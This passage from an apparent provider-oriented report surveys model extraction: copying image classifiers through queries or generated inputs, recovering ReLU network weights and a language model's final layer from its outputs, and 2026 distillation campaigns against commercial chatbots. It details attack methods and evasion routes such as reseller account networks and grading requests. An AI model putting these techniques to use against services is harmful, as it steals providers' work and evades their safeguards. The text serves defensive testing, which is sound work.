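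Liang and colleagues tested query selection on commercial services that recognise emotions in faces and found that it hardly helped. Against Microsoft's service, 1,024 random queries gave 76.7% fidelity and 1,024 selected ones gave 76.5%. With 8,192 queries, random queries gave 83.2% and selected ones 84.0%. On a second set of faces, selection did worse than random querying at every query budget. Their explanation is that the first copy has learned too little about faces to be useful for selecting queries, and by the time it has learned enough, most of the queries have been used.

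Adversarial examples built on the copy can also be used as queries, which are meant to show where the target's decision boundaries lie. On one dataset, 2,048 queries with examples made by PGD raised fidelity against Amazon from 44.6% to 49.4% but cut fidelity against the Chinese service Face++ from 67.8% to 47.5%. A tester should therefore start with random selection and use a more complex method only if it proves better against the target.

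An attacker can save more queries by also training the copy on pictures that the target never labels. Jagielski and colleagues did this with MixMatch, a training method in which the copy predicts labels for unlabelled pictures and then trains on blends of those pictures and the ones the target has labelled. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.75% accuracy, 250 queries produced a copy with 88.0% accuracy and 88.8% fidelity. Ordinary training with 4,000 queries produced one with 86.5% accuracy and 87.4% fidelity.

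The 250-query result may overstate how easily a model can be copied. The attacker already had all the target's training pictures and lacked only the labels. A person could supply 250 labels in an afternoon, so the copy's quality probably owes more to the pictures than to the target. The gain was also smaller on real services, where Liang and colleagues found that MixMatch added about one percentage point of fidelity against Microsoft and six against Amazon. In the Amazon test, it also lowered agreement on adversarial examples, perhaps because blending pictures smooths out the sharp bends in the target's decision boundaries.

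### Inventing the inputs

An attacker with no suitable pictures can generate them. In the method of Truong and colleagues, a second network, the generator *G*, turns random numbers *z* into images. The target *V* and the copy *S* both classify each image, and the loss is the sum of the absolute differences between their logits:

*L* = Σ |*v*ₖ − *s*ₖ|

Training alternates between two goals. The copy changes its weights to reduce *L*, and the generator changes its own to increase it, so it keeps producing images on which the copy still disagrees with the target. In symbols, the procedure looks for

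min over *S*, max over *G*, of the average of *L*(*V*(*G*(*z*)), *S*(*G*(*z*))).

Training the copy takes one query to the target per image. Training the generator takes more queries because it requires the gradient of *L* through the target, whose weights the attacker doesn't have. The attacker estimates this gradient by changing an image slightly in random directions and querying the target again each time.

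Truong and colleagues chose absolute differences because the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of distance between two sets of scores, gives the generator gradients that vanish as the copy improves. Using absolute differences requires logits, which the attacker works out from the confidence scores.

The copy of the house-number classifier reached 99% of the target's accuracy after 2 million queries, and the CIFAR-10 copy reached 92% after 20 million, which is 400 times the number of images in CIFAR-10's training set (50,000). At ten queries per second, the CIFAR-10 attack would take 23 days.

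Real pictures are worth a great deal by comparison. At a price of $1 per 1,000 queries, attacks on two similar CIFAR-10 classifiers would have cost:

| Attacker's pictures | Queries | Cost of queries | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's training pictures, ordinary training | 4,000 | $4 | 86.5% |
| Target's training pictures, MixMatch | 250 | $0.25 | 88.0% |
| Target's training pictures, MixMatch | 4,000 | $4 | 93.3% |
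| None, all generated | 20 million | $20,000 | about 88% |

MAZE and ES Attack, two other methods from the same period, also generate their queries, and MAZE likewise needs millions of them. *CaBaGE* (2024) reduces the number by training several generators at once, filtering their images so that the target receives a balanced mix of difficult ones, and reusing hard examples. It needs up to 75.7% fewer queries than earlier methods to match their final accuracy. Cutting the 20 million queries by that much would still leave 4.9 million. The attacker also pays for computing, and *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) points out that training a generator from scratch adds considerably to that cost.

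*Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) uses far fewer queries, with a budget of 5,000 for CIFAR-10, 1,000 for one subset of ImageNet and only 30 for another. The attacker generates the queries with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, and sends them all in a single round. The figures in the millions came from generators that had to learn everything by querying the target, whereas a public image generator has already learned what a dog or a lorry looks like. A test that uses only the 2020 methods could therefore make a service that sorts everyday objects seem much safer than it is.

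### How commercial services changed between 2020 and 2022

In most of these experiments, the researchers trained the target models themselves. Liang and colleagues instead tested services from Amazon, Microsoft, Face++ and Google that recognise emotions in faces or judge the sentiment of reviews. With about 12,000 random queries from one face dataset, their copies reached 64% fidelity to Amazon's service and 84% to Microsoft's. Part of the gap may arise because Amazon uses eight emotions, while the other services and the dataset use seven.

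To see how the services had changed, they used an archive of 1.76 million queries that other researchers had sent to commercial services from 2020 to 2022. They trained copies on each year's archived answers and compared them. Fidelity rose most against Microsoft's emotion service, by 5.9 percentage points on one dataset between 2020 and 2021. On two other datasets it rose by 1.1 and 0.4 points. Against Amazon's sentiment service it fell by 2.4 points in the first year and 0.2 in the second.

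Liang and colleagues saw no clear pattern in these changes and no sign that the companies had added defences. Microsoft's service had become three points more accurate on the dataset where fidelity jumped, which suggests that an ordinary model update had made the service easier to imitate. A provider should therefore repeat the test after every major update, even if the interface hasn't changed.

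The archive recorded only the highest confidence score for each answer, so Liang and colleagues had to spread the remainder evenly over the other classes. This gave the copies less information to learn from than a real attacker would have. The results are also becoming dated, since Microsoft has withdrawn its emotion service and the comparison ends before most of today's commercial models existed.

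### Making the results comparable

Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, examined 47 papers on copying image classifiers. They argue that two attacks are comparable only if the attackers have the same kind of data, see the same form of output, and either both know the target's architecture or both don't. These conditions give 24 combinations. A quarter of them had no papers, and the largest group had at most 11, which means few published attacks can be ranked against each other.

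Their advice to researchers also suits a company testing its own service:

- State what data, outputs, pretrained networks and knowledge of the architecture the attacker has.
- Report both accuracy and fidelity, together with the target's accuracy, on a complete and unaltered test set.
- Count every query, including any used to check the copy during training.
- Give the number of queries in relation to the size of the target's training set or the target itself.
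- Remove each refinement of the attack in turn to see what it contributes.

A test's query budget can be larger than the number of queries an attack needs. If a tester allows 50,000 queries and the copy stops improving after 20,000, the provider should plan its limits around 20,000.

Pretraining can greatly increase a copy's fidelity. When Liang and colleagues copied Amazon's sentiment service with a language network, fidelity was 36.4% from random weights and 84.5% from public weights pretrained on text unrelated to Amazon. Yet of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, only 18 report how the copy was initialised and only seven report this for the target. Comparing the copy with a baseline that starts from the same pretrained weights shows how much the target's answers contributed to the result.

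Overlap between the query inputs and the target's training data also makes a copy look better than it should. This overlap can be hard to spot, as with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which both come from one larger collection of pictures. Some researchers remove the shared pictures and others report how many there are. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), which still uses Knockoff Nets as one of its two attacks, splits each dataset into 60% for the target, 20% for the attacker and 20% for testing. No example appears twice, but the attacker's data still comes from the same source as the target's, an advantage most real attackers lack.

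How often a copy agrees with the original service can depend heavily on where the test inputs come from. Liang and colleagues trained one copy of Amazon's emotion recognition service on pictures of posed, exaggerated expressions. It agreed with the service on 77.8% of other pictures from that collection, but on only 33.6% of pictures of more natural expressions.

The use of small pictures is the hardest of these problems for a provider to correct for. Of the 47 papers, 45 attack classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, whose pictures are at most 32 pixels wide. Results may not carry over even between these sets, since one attack that queries with noise works on MNIST but fails on CIFAR-10. Oliynyk and colleagues doubt that attacks needing more than 100 queries per training picture would be practical against models for large, detailed images. They also note that people who imitated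 ChatGPT captured its style much better than its factual accuracy. A provider of a language model or a model for large images can't estimate its risk from the published figures and has to run the test on its own service.

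## Judging whether the exact parameters can be recovered

Parameter recovery tries to find the target's own weights rather than build an imitation. By querying their targets, researchers have recovered nearly all the weights of some small networks and one layer of several commercial language models. Most of the methods come from cryptanalysis, the breaking of ciphers. Ciphers and neural networks both use known operations to combine secret numbers with an input that the attacker may choose, but networks are not designed to keep those numbers secret.

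### How a kink gives away a weight

The attacks were developed for networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(0, *z*). A neuron adds a bias to the weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A very small change to the network's input usually switches no neuron between these two cases, so the output changes linearly with the input. The slope changes only where some neuron's total crosses zero. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, and each kink in its output marks a point where a neuron switches.

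An attacker who sends the inputs 0, 1, 3 and 4 to the one-neuron network *f*(*x*) = 2 max(0, 3*x* − 6) gets back 0, 0, 6 and 12. The last two answers lie on a line of slope 6 that reaches zero at *x* = 2, so the slope jumps from 0 to 6 there. This jump is the product of the neuron's incoming weight, 3, and its outgoing weight, 2. No query can reveal the two weights separately, because 6 max(0, *x* − 2) and max(0, 6*x* − 12) give the same answers as the original for every input. The attacker therefore can't recover the exact weights, but any of the three versions is a perfect copy of the function.

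When a network has more than one input, an attacker can use the jumps in slope to work out the ratios between a neuron's weights. For 2 max(0, 3*x* + *y* − 6), the slope jumps by 6 in the *x* direction and by 2 in the *y* direction, so the weight on *x* is three times the weight on *y*. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) measured such jumps in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* by querying points close to each kink.

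### Working through the layers

An attacker who knows the first layer can calculate its output for any input and treat the remaining layers as a smaller network. They repeat the procedure until only the output layer is left. Later layers are harder to recover because the attacker cannot fully control their inputs. For example, a ReLU layer never outputs a negative number, so the next layer never receives one.

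The main obstacle was the sign of each neuron's weights. Since max(0, *z*) = *z* + max(0, −*z*), the one-neuron network above can also be written as 6*x* − 12 + 2 max(0, 6 − 3*x*). In this version the neuron is on when *x* is below 2 instead of above it, but the slope still jumps by 6. The flat stretch shows where the neuron is off in a network this small, but in a larger one other neurons add slopes on both sides of the kink, so an attacker can't tell from the jump alone where the neuron is off. An attacker who gets the sign wrong will miscalculate the input to every later layer.

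For most networks, the 2020 attack had to try every combination of signs in a layer, which means 1,024 combinations for 10 neurons and 2²⁵⁶, a 78-digit number, for 256 neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) describes a faster method. At a kink, the attacker nudges the input in the direction that moves one neuron's total the most, and then in the opposite direction. The nudge reaches the output through that neuron only on the side where the neuron is on, because ReLU blocks it on the other side. Other neurons also react to the nudge, so a single trial can give the wrong sign, but 200 trials per neuron were enough for every hidden layer except the last, which needed a separate method.

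### Results when the service returns numbers

In 2020 Carlini and colleagues recovered a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 100,000 parameters. The attack took about 3 million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output never differed from the target's by more than about 0.00000003. At $1 per 1,000 queries, it would cost $3,000. The deepest network they recovered had three hidden layers but only about 1,100 parameters.

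Canales-Martínez and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters. They found the signs of all 2,048 neurons in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The experiment covered only the signs, although it is often quoted as the recovery of a million-parameter network. For the rest of each neuron's weights, they relied on the 2020 technique and did not time it on this network. Later work combined the two steps and found that recovering the weights took most of the time.

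All of these attackers knew the network's architecture, could submit any numbers as input, and received unrounded 64-bit output. Their targets were also poor classifiers by modern standards. Fully connected ReLU networks like these, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, classify only about 53% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, while the targets in experiments on functional copying scored above 95%.

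### Results when the service returns only labels

Hard labels only partly hide the kinks. The decision boundary between two classes is where their logits are equal. The boundary is flat as long as no neuron switches, because both logits change linearly, and it usually bends where one switches.

Suppose a network with inputs *x* and *y* answers "dog" when *y* is greater than max(0, *x* − 2), and "car" otherwise. The boundary runs along *y* = 0 until *x* = 2 and then turns upward. An attacker can locate points on the boundary by moving an input back and forth until the label changes, and will find the bend at *x* = 2, where the neuron that computes max(0, *x* − 2) switches on. With more inputs, the bends caused by one first-layer neuron all lie in a single flat surface, and the tilt of that surface reveals the neuron's weights up to a common scale factor.

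Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, applied this idea to a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters. They reported that recovering the weights took about 16 hours and recovering the signs took 8.5 hours on a 256-core machine with GPUs, and said they had solved a problem that had been open for decades.

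The 24.5 hours exclude work that a real attack would require. The program used the target's own weights to calculate the boundary's direction, which an attacker would have to estimate through queries. It also assumed that every earlier layer had been recovered perfectly. The timing also left out sorting about a million bends by the neuron that caused them, which would have taken weeks with the simple method described. The experiment showed that each step can work, but not that an outsider could recover the network.

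### The objection about neurons that never switch

The word "polynomial" in the 2024 paper's title means that the work the attack requires grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, pointed out that this holds only if the attacker can observe every neuron switching between on and off within a reasonable number of queries. They trained 20-layer networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and measured how often each neuron was on. Among the neurons most consistently on or off in each layer, the chance of finding one in its rarer state fell exponentially with depth. If that chance fell tenfold with each layer, every extra layer would multiply the necessary queries by ten.

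A neuron that is always off doesn't hinder the attack, because it contributes nothing to the output. One that is always on does affect later layers, and an attacker who never sees it switch cannot recover its weights in the usual way. When Ito and colleagues left out one such neuron in the ninth layer, the weights they recovered in the tenth were slightly wrong. Collecting more bends reduced the error only up to a point.

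They also proposed a remedy for neurons that are always on. Such a neuron never uses the zero part of its ReLU, so it acts as a linear step, and the attacker can recover its combined effect from the kinks of the next layer. The result gives the same answers as the original network as long as the neuron stays on, though the weights differ. The remedy worked in tests on networks with up to 13 such neurons in the fourth layer. These calculations assumed that the attacker could locate kinks without measurement error, and Ito and colleagues left open whether the attack survives the rounding errors that build up from layer to layer.

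The objection therefore casts more doubt on exact recovery than on an attacker's ability to build a working copy. It probably also applies to services that return numerical outputs, since an attacker who sees logits still has to observe a neuron switch on or off.

### What the attacks of 2026 achieved

Three papers from August to October 2026 report progress in label-only recovery. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (August 2026), Chen, Tang and colleagues removed much of the sorting problem, grouping 2,000 bends in about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours using the earlier method. They then attacked a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 64 neurons, using only its labels. They recovered the weights of the first two layers, but not their signs, and stopped after 26 of the 64 neurons in the third.

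Chen and colleagues also carried out the first label-only attack on convolutional networks with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. They recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small digit-reading network from the 1990s, in under 13 hours with about 2 billion queries. Convolution helped the attacker because all the neurons in a channel share one small set of weights, so bends from different neurons provide evidence about the same weights.

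In September, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) presented the first attack that recovers a trained deep network from labels alone, with no access to its internals at any step. An updated version of the 2024 paper had demonstrated a complete attack shortly before, but on an artificial network whose specially constructed weights made the signs easy to find. The new method works out the signs from bends the attacker has already collected, without further queries. It recovered every neuron except those that were off at least 99% of the time. On 100,000 random inputs, the copies matched the target's label 98.5% to 100% of the time.

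The targets were tiny, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and about 14,000 parameters. Even so, the attack took 5.3 billion queries for four layers and 106 billion for six. At ten queries per second, the four-layer attack would take almost 17 years, and at $1 per 1,000 queries it would cost $5.3 million. If the model ran on a customer's own device and answered 10,000 queries per second, the same attack would take six days.

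These figures don't settle the dispute about depth. The jump from 5.3 billion to 106 billion came almost entirely from collecting 20 times as many bends for the deeper networks, and two depths are too few to show how the figure grows with depth. Ito and colleagues found no always-on neurons in these networks, so they didn't face the problem they had raised in 2025. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had found none in their trained eight-layer network either. The objection is based on much deeper networks, and nobody has yet carried out a complete label-only attack on one of those.

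The October paper, *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026), gave its attacker extra help by letting it read the target's gradients, hidden values and weights while recovering as many neurons as it could. The rest of the copy was then trained on the target's labels. Even so, the copies of two CIFAR-10 classifiers agreed with their targets on only 56% and 58% of inputs, while agreement on two small artificial networks was at least 98.9%. Biswas and colleagues caution that high agreement doesn't prove that the weights are right, because different weights can produce the same labels. An attacker who sees only labels can never determine the output layer completely, since doubling all the logits, or adding the same amount to each, leaves every label unchanged.

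| Year | Attack | Output | Hidden layers | What was recovered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Carlini and colleagues | Numbers | 1 of 128 neurons | All weights | 3 million queries |
| 2023 | Canales-Martínez and colleagues | Numbers | 8 of 256 | Signs | 32 minutes |
| 2024 | Carlini and colleagues | Labels | 3 of 256, 1 of 64 | All weights, with access to internals | 24.5 hours, without sorting |
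| August 2026 | Chen and colleagues | Labels | 4 of 64 | Two layers and part of a third, without signs | Up to 4.9 billion queries per layer |
| September 2026 | Ito and colleagues | Labels | 4 or 6 of 16 | All neurons that were on more than 1% of the time | 5.3 or 106 billion queries |

### Recovering part of a language model

None of these methods works on a commercial language model. The attacker can send only tokens, not slightly altered numbers, and the model contains components, such as attention, that the methods cannot handle. It is also at least thousands of times larger than the networks they work on. But its last layer has a separate weakness, which two groups described in March 2024.

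A language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state. The final layer multiplies this list by a matrix of weights to produce one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The length of the list, called the hidden size, is typically a few thousand, while the vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens. The logits are therefore confined to a subspace, a flat slice of the space of all possible logits, with only as many dimensions as the hidden state.

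Imagine a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden size of two. The final layer turns the hidden state (*a*, *b*) into the logits *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. Three prompts might give:

| Prompt | Hidden state (not visible) | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3) |
| Second | (1, 3) | (1, 3, 4) |
| Third | (3, −1) | (3, −1, 2) |

The third row of logits is twice the first minus the second, so it adds no new direction. The logits from every prompt lie in one plane, so the attacker concludes that the hidden size is two. In a real model, rounding makes this pattern slightly inexact, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop in the strength of the directions. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the drop appeared once the attackers had collected slightly more than 2,048 sets of logits.

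The same answers also reveal the layer's weights, up to a change of coordinates. In the example, the true weights for the three tokens are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Reading down the columns of the first two rows of logits gives the attacker (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 4). These weights produce exactly the same logits if the hidden states are converted to the matching coordinates. The attacker cannot tell which coordinates the model uses, and still lacks the rest of the network, which turns text into hidden states.

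Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) applied this to OpenAI's models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The interface returned probabilities for only a few tokens at a time, but customers could raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, which let the researchers reconstruct complete sets of logits. For less than $20, they recovered the whole final layer of two older models, ada and babbage, and found hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they found only the hidden size, for less than $200, and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had approved the experiment and helped confirm the results. Both OpenAI and Google later changed their interfaces.

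*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) used the same property to estimate gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden size at about 4,096, for under $1,000. The paper also showed that the property has legitimate uses. Different models' logits lie in different subspaces, so a customer with one complete set of logits can identify which model produced it and detect some kinds of updates.

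Only a small part of each model leaked. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama, which Carlini and colleagues used as a test case, the final layer holds about 131 million weights, or less than 2% of the total. Competitors can use the hidden size to get a rough idea of how large a secret model is, but they can't run the model with only the hidden size and the final layer.

### Conditions to check

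**Activation type.** ReLU and its variants produce kinks, and smooth functions such as the sigmoid do not. Leaky ReLU, which lets through a fraction of each negative total, may be more exposed than ReLU in some networks. In the deepest hidden layer of one artificial network, Biswas and colleagues recovered 51 to 57 neurons with Leaky ReLU and none with ReLU, but Leaky ReLU did not have this advantage in every network and layer. Kink-based methods don't work on smooth functions, but recovery is still possible in principle. Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that a sigmoid network's outputs for all inputs determine its weights, apart from harmless rearrangements, though his proof gave no practical way to find them. Chen and colleagues cite newer attacks on networks with other activation functions.

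**Depth and architecture.** Researchers have tested parameter recovery on fully connected and simple convolutional networks with a few hidden layers. Each further layer makes recovery harder because it adds rounding errors and makes it more likely that some neurons rarely switch between active and inactive. Providers should not rely on training a network to resist extraction, since *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) reports an attack that defeats one such defence.

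**Numerical precision.** The kink-based attacks assume 64-bit arithmetic, which carries about 16 significant digits, and inputs that the attacker can change by tiny amounts. Many production networks calculate with 16 or 8 bits, and a service that accepts ordinary photographs limits each pixel value to 256 levels. Both make kinks harder to locate, but the experiments do not show how much rounding would stop an attack. Running at 16 bits does not protect a language model's final layer, because the method for recovering that layer worked on open models at that precision.

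**Access to logits.** Unrounded confidence scores are as useful as logits for finding kinks. For small networks, returning only labels raises the number of queries needed from millions to billions, which makes recovery impractical through a paid interface but not on a device without a query limit. Providers of language models should check whether customers can combine interface features to get complete sets of logits, even if no single answer contains them. They can test this by running the hidden-size attack on their own service, where they know the correct result.

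## Recognising large-scale copying of language models

Nobody has recovered more than one layer of a commercial language model through its interface, but an attacker who only wants the model's abilities can train another model on the text it generates. In 2026, American AI companies and US security agencies accused several Chinese developers of doing this through thousands of fake accounts. The accusations describe the traffic in detail but are much vaguer about what the developers gained from it.

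### How a language model is imitated

In the simplest method, the attacker collects prompts with the target's answers and fine-tunes another model on them. Fine-tuning continues the training of a model that can already handle language. It minimises the loss −Σ ln *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the probability the copy gives the *i*-th token of the target's answer, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. Suppose the target answered "It is raining" and the copy gave those three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The loss would be 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02, and training would adjust the copy's weights to make the same words more likely.

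Each token works like a hard label, because the text shows which token the target model produced but not how likely the alternatives were. A 500-token answer contains 500 such labels, so one request yields far more training material than one request to an image classifier.

Prompts are easy to find. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), a study of ChatGPT imitations, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues gathered about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on a sharing website, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat channels, all without sending OpenAI a request. Attackers can also reuse answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with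 a cheaper OpenAI model, producing 10,750 bilingual training examples for one of Alibaba's models.

An attacker can also use the target as a grader. The copy generates several answers to a question, the target scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If four answers score 3, 8, 5 and 6 out of 10, the average is 5.5, so training favours the second and fourth answers over the other two. Grading requests contain a lot of text from the attacker's model but need only a short reply, so a provider that looks only for accounts generating large amounts of text could miss them.

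### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

Many recent models generate a reasoning trace, which is step-by-step working in text, before the final answer. Asked "What is 17 × 24?", a model might write in its trace that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add the two to get the final answer, 408. A copy trained on the trace sees a procedure that also works for other pairs of numbers, rather than just the product of one pair. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives this as the reason imitators seek out traces.

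Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that a model distilled from a leading one can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even if the collected exchanges hardly mention them. Anthropic and Google now summarise their models' reasoning before customers see it.

### How much a copy gains

Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT data. About 70 paid raters, who didn't know which model had written which answer, judged about 70% of the best copy's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on every benchmark of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the copies trained on general conversations did no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes did worse. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised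 style, which hid their factual errors from raters who didn't check.

Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 6,000 question-and-answer pairs about facts from Wikipedia, and a copy trained on these pairs came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. Starting from a larger model also helped more than adding imitation data. They concluded that broad imitation would need either a better starting model or an enormous, more varied dataset.

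In *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) tested narrow copying with very few queries. Their method, LoRD, has the copy generate two answers and uses the target's answer to decide which one training should favour. They trained Meta's Llama 3 8B to copy OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. The translation scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how many short word sequences match a reference translation. The last row gives the share of correct answers.

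| Task | Queries | Before copying | Ordinary fine-tuning | LoRD | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 16 | 0.105 | 0.245 | 0.249 | 0.313 |
| German to English | 16 | 0.130 | 0.302 | 0.308 | 0.377 |
| Finnish to English | 16 | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.196 | 0.252 |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 64 | 62.2% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 82.8% |

LoRD closed between two thirds and four fifths of the gap on these tasks, and ordinary fine-tuning did nearly as well on two of them. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the copy started only two percentage points behind the target and made no clear gain.

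Sixteen examples can't teach a model Czech, so much of the improvement probably came from learning what kind of answer the test expected. A baseline trained on 16 human translations would show how much the target contributed. Liang, Ye and colleagues describe the target as a model with 175 billion parameters, but in 2024 other researchers estimated its hidden size at about 4,096, which is typical of models with around 7 billion. So the experiment may not show a small model copying a much larger one.

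Less has been published about the models of 2026. Anthropic reported that its own research found "significant uplift" in coding, logical reasoning and agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and works through many steps by itself. It said this took fewer exchanges (a request and its answer) than the alleged campaigns had collected, but it gave no figures. The claim is plausible because both conditions that Gudibande and colleagues set in 2023 are now easier to meet. Developers can start from far better models, and the largest reported campaign involved more than 1,700 times as many exchanges as the 2023 dataset had examples.

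### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Developer | Exchanges | What it sought | Grounds for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
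| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic tasks, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Metadata matching the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, use of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and said the developers went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

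In a June letter, Anthropic also accused Alibaba, the Chinese technology group behind the Qwen models, of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports the figures as more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a programmer could easily reach in ordinary work.

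By September, Anthropic had linked campaigns to seven Chinese developers and published counts for five. The counts cover different periods, so the last column gives a rough daily average, with May to July taken as 92 days.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
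| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is less than a tenth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate was more than half of Alibaba's. The Alibaba figure covers some of the same weeks as the one in the June letter, so the two can't be added together.

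Anthropic also described ways of collecting exchanges without writing prompts. It said that Moonshot had passed its own customers' requests to Claude, shown them the answers as if they came from its Kimi model, and kept some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, almost 300,000 requests went through 5,380 accounts this way, an average of fewer than six per account per day. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors who had obtained them from intermediaries, and MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company.

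Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports similar attempts on Google's Gemini models, including one campaign of over 100,000 prompts that was apparently meant to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the campaign as it happened. It named no company, and attributed such attempts in general to private firms and researchers around the world, so a provider shouldn't look only for Chinese competitors.

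### The US advisory and the replies to it

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, and said it had considerably shortened their development times and cut their costs.

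The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core. That is weak support, because a company can make heavy use of a method that contributes only part of its results. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have been thinking of later versions, but the claim can't be right for the original R1. SecureWorld points out that the agencies offered no direct evidence for their statement that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

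China rejected the charges the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called them groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry credited China's progress to the country's own technological strength.

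Chinese officials also defended distillation as standard practice in private talks with the US Commerce Department in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment by then. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who saw the accusations as an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors.

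The Chinese defence is right about the technique, as the US agencies concede. The charge of a double standard also has some force, since CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American AI companies face lawsuits for training on other people's copyrighted work. But the defence doesn't address the alleged false accounts and stolen payment cards, which would break a provider's rules whatever the customer did with the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict the use of their models' output to develop competing models.

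### How much distillation contributes

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to AsiaOne.

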